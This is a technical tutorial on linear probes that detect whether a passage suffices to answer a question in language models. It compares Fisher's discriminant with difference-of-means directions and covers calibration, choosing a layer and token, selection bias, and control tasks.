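log [P(sufficient | h) / P(insufficient | h)] = (Σ⁻¹Δμ) · (h − m) + log(π₁/π₀)

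Here m is the midpoint between the class averages, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of sufficient and insufficient examples. This has the same form as a logistic probe, whose log-odds are a weighted sum plus a constant. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data logistic regression finds a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, Fisher's linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score has a higher AUROC under these assumptions.

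Multiplying the difference of means, Δμ, by Σ⁻¹ reduces the influence of noise that several coordinates share, which Δμ alone does not correct for. The two directions are the same when the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, because Σ⁻¹ then only rescales Δμ.

If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. Fisher's direction is still useful but no longer optimal, as *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) notes. The covariances may well differ between sufficient and insufficient contexts. A context can fall short in several ways, so activations from insufficient contexts may be more spread out than those from sufficient ones.

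### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and sufficient examples average (1, 0) while insufficient ones average (−1, 0). The difference of means is then Δμ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because a nuisance variable, such as passage length, raises both.

The difference of means ignores the second coordinate, whose average is the same in both classes. For Fisher's direction, the inverse of Σ is

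Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

so Σ⁻¹Δμ is about (5.56, −4.44), which points the same way as (1, −0.8). The second coordinate says nothing about sufficiency by itself, but it shows how much of the first coordinate is due to the nuisance. Take an insufficient example at (0.6, 1.8) and a sufficient one at (−0.4, −1.5). The first coordinate alone ranks them wrongly. With the weights (1, −0.8), they score −0.84 and 0.80, which is the right order.

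To get the AUROC, draw one example from each class and subtract the insufficient score from the sufficient one. The result is Gaussian with mean w · Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, where wᵀΣw is the variance of the score within a class. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ( w · Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. For the difference of means, the score has variance 1 and the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. For the weights (1, −0.8), the signal is still 2, but the variance drops to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and the AUROC rises to 0.99.

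Now suppose that a different nuisance dominates the new data. It raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so the correlation becomes −0.8. Subtracting the second coordinate now adds noise, which raises the variance of the score to 1 + 0.64 + 1.28 = 2.92 and lowers the AUROC to 0.80. The AUROC of the difference of means stays at 0.92 because that direction does not depend on the correlation. The table also includes a compromise between the two directions.

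| Weights | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (1, −0.4), compromise | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| (1, −0.8), Fisher's direction | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

This example shows that the cruder probe can transfer better to new data, but not that it always will. Fisher's direction still does better whenever the new correlation is above 0.4, so a moderate change in correlation would not reverse the order. The example also keeps Δμ fixed. If the class averages in the new data differed only in the second coordinate, the difference of means would do no better than chance.

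### What happens with real activations

The AUROC formula works quite well outside the toy example. Lee and colleagues tested three models on three datasets and found that the class averages lay 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the difference of means. From these distances, the formula predicts AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87, the same range they measured, even though their tests rejected a Gaussian shape in every case.

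The difference of means averaged 0.834 in those experiments, against 0.952 for the penalised logistic probe. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed the component along Δμ from the activations, detection fell to 0.499. The worked example shows how both results can occur. Deleting its first coordinate leaves only the second, which has an AUROC of 0.5 alone but improves the score when used with the first.

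Computing Σ⁻¹Δμ directly is hard because Σ is so large. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, Δμ has 4,096 entries and Σ has about 8.4 million distinct ones. With only 1,200 examples, the estimated Σ has no inverse at all. A standard remedy is to add a constant λ to every coordinate's variance:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back the difference of means, and a smaller one makes more use of the correlations. The compromise in the table is λ = 1, the average variance of the two coordinates.

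Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC across this family for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. AUROC was highest, at 0.96–0.98, when λ was near the average variance, while the difference of means reached only 0.60–0.89. Lee and colleagues likewise got 0.920 from a version of Fisher's discriminant that shrinks the estimated covariance in a similar way. That closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and their best logistic probe, so most of the logistic probe's advantage in their experiments probably came from this correction for correlated noise.

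The gap was smaller for answerability. When Lavi and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, the difference of means averaged an F1 of 83.7 on Llama-3-8B and 82.4 on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 86.5 and 87.8 for logistic regression. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fitting method, because the logistic probe had the 800 validation examples as extra training data. Zhang and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem, because they standardised the activations for the logistic probe but not for the difference of means.

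All of these results come from test data that resembles the training data. Marks and Tegmark use Σ⁻¹Δμ only on such data and plain Δμ on any other dataset. Schouten and colleagues left out the Σ⁻¹ version because they built their test data differently from their training data. The worked example supports this caution, and Lavi and colleagues' difference-of-means probes lost less performance than their logistic ones on most new datasets.

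### Belrose's worst-case argument

There is also a theoretical argument for the difference of means, but it concerns changing activations rather than reading them. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the difference of means to a model's activations usually changed its true-or-false answers more than adding the logistic direction did. Nora Belrose later offered an explanation in *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*, a post for the research group EleutherAI.

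Applying the argument to sufficiency means assuming that the model computes its own internal score, β · h + α, for something like sufficiency. Nobody knows β, and the score may track a different concept from the one behind the labels, for example whether the passage contains a name of the right kind. Belrose mainly assumes that the score is linear in the activation h and that, on the researcher's labels, it has a lower loss than the best constant guess. The loss must be convex and must never increase as the score moves towards the correct label. Logistic loss meets both conditions.

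It follows that β · Δμ > 0. Suppose instead that the model's average score were no higher for sufficient examples than for insufficient ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average would not increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average would not increase it either, since the sufficient examples' score would rise or stay the same and the insufficient examples' score would fall or stay the same. Every example would then have the same score, so a constant guess would do at least as well as the model, which contradicts the assumption. Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β · Δμ > 0 beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting. Requiring β to beat a constant guess on the labels therefore rules out only half of its possible directions.

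Someone who wants to raise the model's score must choose a push u without knowing β. A push of length 1 changes the score by β · u. If u has any component at right angles to Δμ, some permitted β has a large component opposing it, and for that β the push lowers the score. Only a push along Δμ avoids lowering the score for every permitted β.

In the worked example, β could be (1, 2), which ranks the training data with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the model's score by 1, but adding (1, −0.8), the better probe, lowers it by 0.6.

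The guarantee is weak because it ensures that the push goes the right way, but not that the effect is large. It fails if the model has no linear score for the concept, or if that score is unrelated to the labels. It also does not show that the difference of means is the better probe on new data. Belrose mentions evidence that this method reads concepts robustly when the data changes, but leaves the explanation to future work.

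### Choosing a threshold

A probe needs a threshold to classify examples. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and equally common, the best threshold for Fisher's direction is the midpoint between the class averages, as *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes. Otherwise, one can choose a threshold from the ROC curve, which plots the share of sufficient examples that the probe accepts against the share of insufficient examples that it accepts, for every possible threshold. A perfect probe reaches the corner where these shares are 1 and 0. Lavi and colleagues chose the threshold whose point on the validation curve was closest to this corner. They treated unanswerable questions as the class to accept.

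Take the five scores from the first section: 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3 for sufficient examples, and 0.6 and −1.0 for insufficient ones.

| Threshold | Sufficient accepted | Insufficient accepted | Distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.33 |

The rule picks 1. A threshold of 0 also classifies four of the five correctly, but it accepts half of the insufficient examples.

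A threshold that works well on one set of examples can work badly on another. In Zhang and colleagues' interview scenarios, logistic probes whose negative training examples had no added sentence ranked evidence above an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly within each scenario. But with the thresholds from training, their balanced accuracy on new scenarios was only 0.638 for Qwen and 0.589 for Gemma. Resetting the thresholds raised it to 0.898 and 0.920.

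A probe can rank the two versions of every scenario correctly even when no single threshold works for all scenarios. If the sufficient and insufficient versions score 3 and 2 in one scenario but 1 and 0 in another, each pair is in the right order, but no threshold classifies all four examples correctly. The AUROC over all four is 0.75.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A probability is more useful than a raw score when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that giving an unsupported answer is five times as bad as withholding a correct one, and that the model answers correctly whenever the context suffices. The model should then answer only if the probability that the context suffices is above 5/6.

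Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with two fitted numbers:

p = σ(as + b)

It chooses a and b by minimising the logistic loss on labelled examples, with the direction held fixed. These examples should be separate from those used to fit the direction, because the two classes' scores are usually further apart on the training set than on new data. Zhang and colleagues divided 48 SQuAD articles into three groups, one each for fitting the weights, calibrating and checking, and used all six possible assignments. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used cross-validation to calibrate a linear support vector machine, another classifier whose scores are not probabilities.

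The constant b depends on how common sufficient contexts are in the calibration set. If 50% of contexts are sufficient there but 80% are sufficient in deployment, and the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, b should increase by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This correction raises a predicted probability of 0.5 to 0.8.

Brier loss is the average of (p − y)². If a fraction q of the contexts with a given score really suffice, the expected loss at that score is

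q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero when p = q, so it is best to report the true frequency. The first term remains, and only a score that separates the classes better can reduce it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, poor calibration accounted for 0.006 of the 0.088 Brier loss of Qwen's native-trained probe on SQuAD.

As long as a is positive, Platt scaling is strictly increasing, so it keeps the examples in the same order and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression, another calibration method, fits a step function that never decreases but can be flat, so it can create ties. On the five scores above, it would give 0.3 and 0.6 the same probability. Those two were in the wrong order, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92. On new data, ties can also lower the AUROC.

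In the two-coordinate example, recalibration can correct the probe's probabilities but doesn't change how it ranks examples. With balanced classes and a correlation of 0.8, the correct slope for Fisher's score (the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second) is a = 2/0.36, or about 5.6. A score of 1 then means a 99.6% chance that the context suffices. After the correlation flips, the correct slope is 2/2.92, or about 0.68, and the same score means a 66% chance. Recalibrating the probe after the flip lowers its expected Brier loss at that score from 0.33 to 0.22 but leaves its AUROC at 0.80.

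## Choosing the layer and the token position

A language model with 32 layers has 32 activations at every token, and a probe fitted to each would have its own direction and AUROC. People who build a sufficiency probe usually try many combinations of layer and token and keep one. How they choose affects what the probe measures, and if they choose using the same examples they use to score the probe, the score will tend to be too high.

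### Three selection rules

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common approach is to train a probe at every layer, and sometimes at every token, and keep the best one. "Best" usually means the highest AUROC on validation examples, which are labelled examples held out of the fitting. This rule selects for accuracy on data that resemble the training set, regardless of which feature produces that accuracy. For example, if insufficient contexts happen to be shorter and an early layer encodes length well, the rule may pick that layer.

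*Knowing When to Stop* (2025) uses sufficiency probes to decide how much of a long context a model needs to read. It probes every attention head in the model, rather than whole layers, and keeps the five with the highest validation F1, mostly from middle layers. Using more than five heads brought little gain and sometimes did worse.

Another rule is to choose the layer with the best average score across several datasets. Suppose probes at layer 12 have an AUROC of 0.95 on SQuAD and 0.71 on medical questions, while those at layer 18 have 0.92 and 0.85. The rule selects layer 18, which has the higher average (0.885 against 0.83), even though layer 12 is better on SQuAD. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of in-context learning, similarly chose layer 9 because the probes for all of its domains were close to their best there. The rule favours a signal that the datasets share, but a dataset that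 has helped to choose the layer is no longer a fair test of transfer.

The remaining rule is to add each candidate direction to the activations while the model runs and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most, regardless of the probe's accuracy. Lavi and colleagues chose their answerability directions this way. *PERSONA* (2026) tested ten personality-trait vectors at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B and chose layer 20, which gave the strongest effect for eight of the ten.

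### How Lavi and colleagues chose a direction

Lavi and colleagues took 4,000 examples from each of SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, half of them answerable. For each dataset, they used 1,200 examples to compute directions, 800 to choose among the directions and set the threshold, and 2,000 for the final test. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and prompted both models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

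Chat templates add a few tokens between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. Lavi and colleagues computed a difference of means at each of these tokens in every layer. Llama-3's template has five such tokens, counting the line break at the end, and the model has 32 layers, so there are 160 candidate directions.

They then added each candidate to the activation at its own layer and token position and recorded p, the model's probability that the next token is "un", which is the first token of "unanswerable" in both models. A candidate's steering score is the average of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), over the validation examples.

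Suppose the model normally gives "un" a probability of 0.10 on some example, so the log-odds are log(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. If adding the direction raises the probability to 0.60, the log-odds rise by about 2.60, to log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The score uses only the final log-odds, but the starting value is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by the rise would give the same order.

Log-odds give a lot of weight to changes in small probabilities. If the probability that the model abstains rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-odds increase by 2.31, but the model still almost never abstains. A rise from 0.10 to 0.60 increases them only slightly more. A direction can therefore score well without changing many replies.

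For Llama, the rule picked layer 16 of 32 and the last template token on all four datasets. For Gemma, which has 48 layers, it picked layer 26 on RepLiQA and layer 27 on the other three. It again picked the last token, except on MuSiQue, where it picked the fourth token from the end. Lavi and colleagues point out that these middle-layer choices fit earlier work in which lower layers captured wording, middle layers captured abstract meaning and upper layers were more specific to the task.

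The table gives results when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. Each F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column gives the scores for the models' own replies to the prompt that allowed "unanswerable" as an answer.

| Dataset | Model | Validation AUROC | F1, direction | F1, logistic probe | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
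| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama | 0.93 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| | Gemma | 0.93 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 80.3 |
| RepLiQA | Llama | 0.99 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 68.1 |
| | Gemma | 0.96 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 0.86 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| | Gemma | 0.87 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| MuSiQue | Llama | 0.91 | 77.1 | 83.0 | 69.6 |
| | Gemma | 0.88 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
| Average | Llama | | 83.7 | 86.5 | 72.2 |
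| | Gemma | | 82.4 | 87.8 | 75.7 |

The logistic probe did better in every row, though it had more training data. The direction beat the model's replies in six of the eight rows. For Gemma, it matched the replies on Natural Questions and was 3.3 points behind on MuSiQue, so asking the model would have worked at least as well on those two datasets. The biggest gains were on RepLiQA, where most of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the question alone.

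Lavi and colleagues also tested whether two directions would work better than one. They took the two candidates with the highest steering scores from different layers and tokens, and added their projections. Averaged over all pairings of training and test dataset, F1 rose from 72.6 to 73.3, or from 82.3 to 82.5 when they reset the threshold for each test dataset.

### What the steering score rewards

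The steering score ranks candidate directions by how strongly they make the model abstain, without using the validation labels. Half of the validation examples are answerable, and a direction gains as much from making the model reply "unanswerable" to these as to the examples whose passages are insufficient. Labels are used only earlier, to compute the candidate directions.

The strongest direction for abstention may not be the best one for detecting sufficiency. Suppose one candidate has an AUROC of 0.95 and brings the average log-odds to −1, while another has an AUROC of 0.88 and brings them to 1.5. The rule selects the second, though the first is the better probe. This could happen if the second is more closely tied to the model's decision to write "un", which can depend on things other than the passage, such as how cautious the model is after training.

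The length of a direction can also affect its steering score. When Lavi and colleagues compared candidates, they added each difference of means at its full length, so longer ones shifted the activations further. AUROC doesn't depend on the direction's length, but it depends on how spread out the examples are. A layer where the class averages are far apart can therefore get a high steering score even if the examples within each class vary so much that the probe often misranks them.

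The token "un" is also an imperfect stand-in for abstention, because a model can abstain by writing "The passage does not mention his birth year", which starts with "The". *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of refusals in models that take images and text, uses the log-odds of a set of tokens including "Sorry" and "I". A larger set catches more kinds of refusal, though "I" can also begin an ordinary answer. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds other safeguards by rejecting directions from the last fifth of the layers and directions whose removal changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much.

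Still, the rule has an advantage over choosing by AUROC. A probe that detects passage length can have a high AUROC even if length doesn't affect what the model writes. Adding that direction would do little, so its steering score would be low. The directions the rule picked were also good probes, with validation AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.99. But Lavi and colleagues published ROC curves only for those directions, so we can't tell whether another layer would have made a better probe.

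### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

If the same layer were best for both purposes, the choice of rule would matter little, but studies of other concepts disagree about how often this is the case.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, probes performed best at the last layer. To test steering, they added a direction for joy and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that the model's writing expressed joy. Adding the direction at the last layer raised this probability by only 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Adding the direction at layer 18 alone raised the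 probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though the confidence interval just included zero.

*Stories in Space* reports a similar result. Layer 9 worked well for reading in every domain, but steering at that layer alone did not change the model's behavior. The effect faded within a few layers and reached the output only when the intervention covered a range of layers.

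In speech models, whether the most accurate layer for probing is also the best layer for steering depends on the model and the concept. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit from steering across layers. For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004, and probing worked best at layer 9 but steering at layer 23. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and probing worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

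*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found closer agreement between class separation and steering performance in three language models. It ranked layers by d′, the distance between two classes relative to the spread within them, which increases with AUROC when the classes are Gaussian with equal variance. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and trying the top three layers gave 97%. The shortfall was largest for hallucination, the behaviour in that study closest to answering without support.

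The middle layer is also an unreliable default for steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that steering there had no effect on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, but worked at layers chosen by converting each layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word.

None of these studies measured sufficiency, so they don't show how much accuracy a sufficiency probe loses when its layer and position are chosen by steering score. For a detector, validation AUROC is the more direct criterion, because it measures how well the probe separates sufficient from insufficient contexts. Someone who wants a direction that also controls abstention has a reason to use the steering score, but should also report the AUROC of every candidate so that readers can see how much detection performance is lost.

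### Which token to read

Most sufficiency probes read the activation at the last prompt token. That position can attend to the whole prompt, and with a fixed template the token is the same every time, so differences in activation between examples cannot come from the token itself. Yeh and Li (2026) add in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* that the model predicts the start of its reply directly from this activation.

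Probing the last token also has a drawback, because its activation may reflect what the model is about to write as well as what it has read. Yeh and Li gave three models questions with relevant documents, unhelpful documents on the right topic, or random documents. Random documents moved the last token's activation far from where it was with no document. The models abstained more often when the activation had moved further.

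In base models, both this movement and the abstentions largely disappeared. On trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B could answer from memory, the instruction-tuned version abstained 97.6% of the time when given a random document, while the base version abstained 3.8% of the time. Since the random documents were equally useless to both versions, much of the movement seems to reflect the coming refusal, although instruction tuning could also have changed how the model represents missing information.

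The best layer can depend on the kind of negative example. In Llama-4-17B, activations for random documents formed a separate group by layer 23, but those for relevant documents and unhelpful documents overlapped until about layer 35 and did not fully separate even by the end. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that a direction detected replaced text as early as layer 11. A layer that works well on crude negatives may be too early for passages that are on topic but lack the answer. However, the Llama-4 layer numbers come from two-dimensional plots, and a probe can find differences that such plots don't show.

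Slobodkin and colleagues instead probe at the first generated token, which is already part of the model's reply. If that token is "un", a probe can predict the label by recognising the token, and part of its score then comes from the reply.

Probing later tokens helps when predicting whether an answer is correct. In *HARISSA* (2026), probes that read the model's state after its answer had an AUROC of 0.83 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.63 at the end of the prompt. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the figures were 0.92 and 0.81. Correctness depends on the answer, which the model has not yet written when the prompt ends. Unless the model works through the passage in writing before it answers, there is less reason to expect a similar gain for sufficiency, which depends only on the prompt.

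One can also pool the activations of many tokens, for example by averaging them, but this works badly when the passage comes before the question, as in Lavi and colleagues' prompt. The passage's activations cannot depend on a later question, so they are the same whether or not the question is answerable. If the passage has 200 tokens and 20 tokens follow it, averaging all 220 shrinks the difference between an answerable and an unanswerable question to one eleventh of the difference over the last 20. The passage's topic and style remain in the average almost undiluted. Putting the question first would let the passage's activations carry information about sufficiency.

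Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with max pooling, which keeps the largest value across tokens. The last token separated the classes better for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tested. Other researchers read tokens tied to the concept, such as the words of the exact answer for truthfulness. A sufficiency probe cannot use the answer's words in the passage, because an insufficient passage usually doesn't contain them.

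The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's next move through a grid from its reasoning about the path. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Using tokens where the model was closer to naming a direction, instead of random tokens, raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer. Tokens in a long chain of reasoning differ much more than the few at the end of a chat template, so searching among template tokens probably helps less.

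### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

A validation AUROC has random error because the validation set is a sample, so the highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate. Suppose 160 candidate combinations of layer and token position all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard error of 0.02. The largest of the 160 errors is on average 2.67 standard errors above zero, so the best candidate's measured AUROC will be about 0.95 on average.

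Real candidates are not independent. They are scored on the same examples, and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. If every pair of errors has correlation r, each error is the sum of a part common to all candidates and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score together, so it cannot affect which candidate wins. Only the candidate's own part matters, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r) times the total. The expected excess shrinks by the same factor:

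excess = m × SE × √(1 − r)

where SE is the standard error and m is the average maximum of that many independent standard Gaussian variables. The table uses a standard error of 0.02.

| Candidates | m | Excess, r = 0 | Excess, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one token, 32 layers) | 2.07 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 160 (five tokens, 32 layers) | 2.67 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 1,024 (32 heads in each of 32 layers) | 3.25 | 0.065 | 0.021 |

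The excess is also smaller if one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because it would score highest without luck. More examples also reduce the excess. For an AUROC of 0.9, a standard error of 0.02 corresponds to a little over 100 examples of each class. With 400 of each, as in Lavi and colleagues' validation sets, the standard error is about 0.011, and 160 independent candidates would give an excess of about 0.03.

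The remedy is to make every choice on training-side data and use the test data only once. These choices include the layer, the token, the penalty, the threshold and, if one tried several, the wording of the prompt. Lavi and colleagues followed this procedure, so their test scores do not have this bias.

In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to predict how relevant a passage is to a search query. They had only 54 queries, so they divided them into five groups and used each in turn as the test set, choosing the layer and penalty on validation queries from the other four groups. They also reported the results of choosing the layer on the test queries, which show how much this mistake can matter.

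They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the version of the task closest to sufficiency, passages that were related to the query but did not answer it counted as negatives. Choosing the layer on the test queries rather than on a validation set raised the average kappa for this version from 0.269 to 0.281. When the probes predicted all four grades of relevance, the average rose from 0.384 to 0.403, and the largest rise for any one model was from 0.322 to 0.359. Some of these gains may be real, because choosing on a small validation set can result in a worse layer.

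Fixing the layer before looking at any results avoids the problem, and it may reduce performance very little. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance to read their models at about 0.44 of their depth. When they later tried ten depths, the mean AUROC across concepts at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best in every model.

### Reporting a whole layer curve

A plot of AUROC against layer is more informative than the score at the chosen layer alone, because it shows whether the choice mattered. The plot can use test data as long as the main result comes from the layer chosen beforehand. It is best to mark that layer on the plot even if another scores higher, and to state how many layers and token positions were candidates.

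The curve also needs error bands, because a peak is often only the highest point of a plateau. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), detection was about equally good over a broad range of upper-middle layers, with a peak at layer 23. The paper used layers 23 and 24 together, because the gain from adding a third layer was smaller than the width of the confidence interval. A peak like this is weak evidence that the model computes a concept at one particular layer.

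One reasonable convention is to treat all layers within one standard error of the best as tied. When two particular layers are compared, their scores share much of their error because they come from the same examples. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the passages, recomputing both AUROCs each time and recording the difference. If the middle 95% of those differences includes zero, the data do not show which layer is better.

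A horizontal line marking the score of a classifier that sees only the text makes the curve easier to interpret, especially on a dataset like RepLiQA, where such a classifier does well. The plot should also show whether layers are numbered from zero or one, because Zhang and colleagues start at zero and Lavi and colleagues start at one, so "layer 20" refers to a different layer in each paper.

A layer-by-layer performance curve from one dataset may not hold for another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that answerability probes trained on SQuAD did much worse on equations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 than at layer 31. A claim about transfer should therefore come with a curve for each test dataset.

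## Checking whether the score tracks sufficiency or something correlated with it

The first possibility to rule out is that the probe has only memorised its training examples. Even if it hasn't, its score may track shortcuts such as passage length and question wording, or the model's chance of answering correctly.

### Why a perfect training score means nothing

If three points in a plane don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them under any labelling. With four points, straight lines can produce at most 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put opposite corners in the same class.

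The same reasoning works in higher dimensions. To classify every training example correctly, it is enough to find weights w and a constant b such that

w · hᵢ + b = tᵢ

for every example i, where tᵢ is 1 if the context suffices and −1 if it does not. Each example adds one equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns (d weights and the constant). For up to d + 1 points in general position, which means without coincidental alignments, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

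Lavi and colleagues used 1,200 training examples, and Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates. Fitting a linear probe to that data gives 1,200 equations in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a bias). Even if the labels were assigned by coin flip, infinitely many directions would classify all 1,200 examples correctly.

A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965, restated in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), gives the exact count. For m points in general position and n unknowns, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can produce is

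2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n − 1)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. This equals 2^m, the number of all possible labellings, as long as m is at most n. When m is twice n, it is exactly half of them. Even with 8,194 examples, then, a linear classifier on Llama's activations could fit half of all possible labellings perfectly.

Real activations may not be in general position, but linear classifiers still often separate the training data perfectly. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of logistic probes, a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

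The difference of means has no weights to fit, so it cannot match arbitrary labels perfectly, but its training AUROC is still too high. Suppose the activations are noise with the same variance in all d coordinates, and the labels are random, with n examples in each class. The class averages differ by chance, and every training example contributes to that difference. Along the resulting direction, the averages lie about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart, so the AUROC formula for Gaussian classes gives Φ(√(d/n)). With d = 4,096 and n = 600, the training AUROC is above 0.99, while the expected AUROC on new examples is 0.5. The effect is smaller in real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions. If 100 directions shared all the variation equally, the training AUROC would be 0.66.

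### Held-out groups and shuffled labels

Testing on held-out examples solves this problem only if they don't overlap with the training examples. Suppose a dataset has two sufficient versions of each context, with different distractors but the same answer paragraph. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can classify the second by recognising the paragraph. All examples that share a passage or a question should therefore be in the same set.

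Grouping by question also matters when scoring the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Across different questions, a probe could succeed by recognising hard questions. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they did separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. The equivalent measure for sufficiency is the share of questions for which the sufficient context scores above the insufficient one.

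Another check is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and score it against the true test labels. Over many shuffles, the AUROC should average 0.5. If each repetition includes the choice of layer, an average above 0.5 can be a sign that the researcher chose the layer using test data. This check does not detect passages shared between the training and test sets, because shuffling also breaks the link between a passage and its label.

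It is better to run a few hundred shuffles than one, and to check that the real AUROC lies outside their range. With 1,000 test examples in each class, as in Lavi and colleagues' test sets, sampling error alone gives a shuffled AUROC a standard error of about 0.013 around 0.5. Individual shuffles can fall much further above or below 0.5, because a direction computed from random labels may lie partly along the real direction or against it.

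Passing this check is only weak evidence that a probe tracks sufficiency. Shuffling destroys every relationship between text and label, including the shortcuts, so a probe that detected only the length of RepLiQA's documents would pass easily.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

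| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but far better at memorising random ones. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that it memorises too. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

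*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs from the real task in more than its random labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has a single tag in the control task. The best model for the control task memorises the vocabulary and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide to a probe's capacity, and subtracting the control score does not leave a pure measure of linguistic knowledge.

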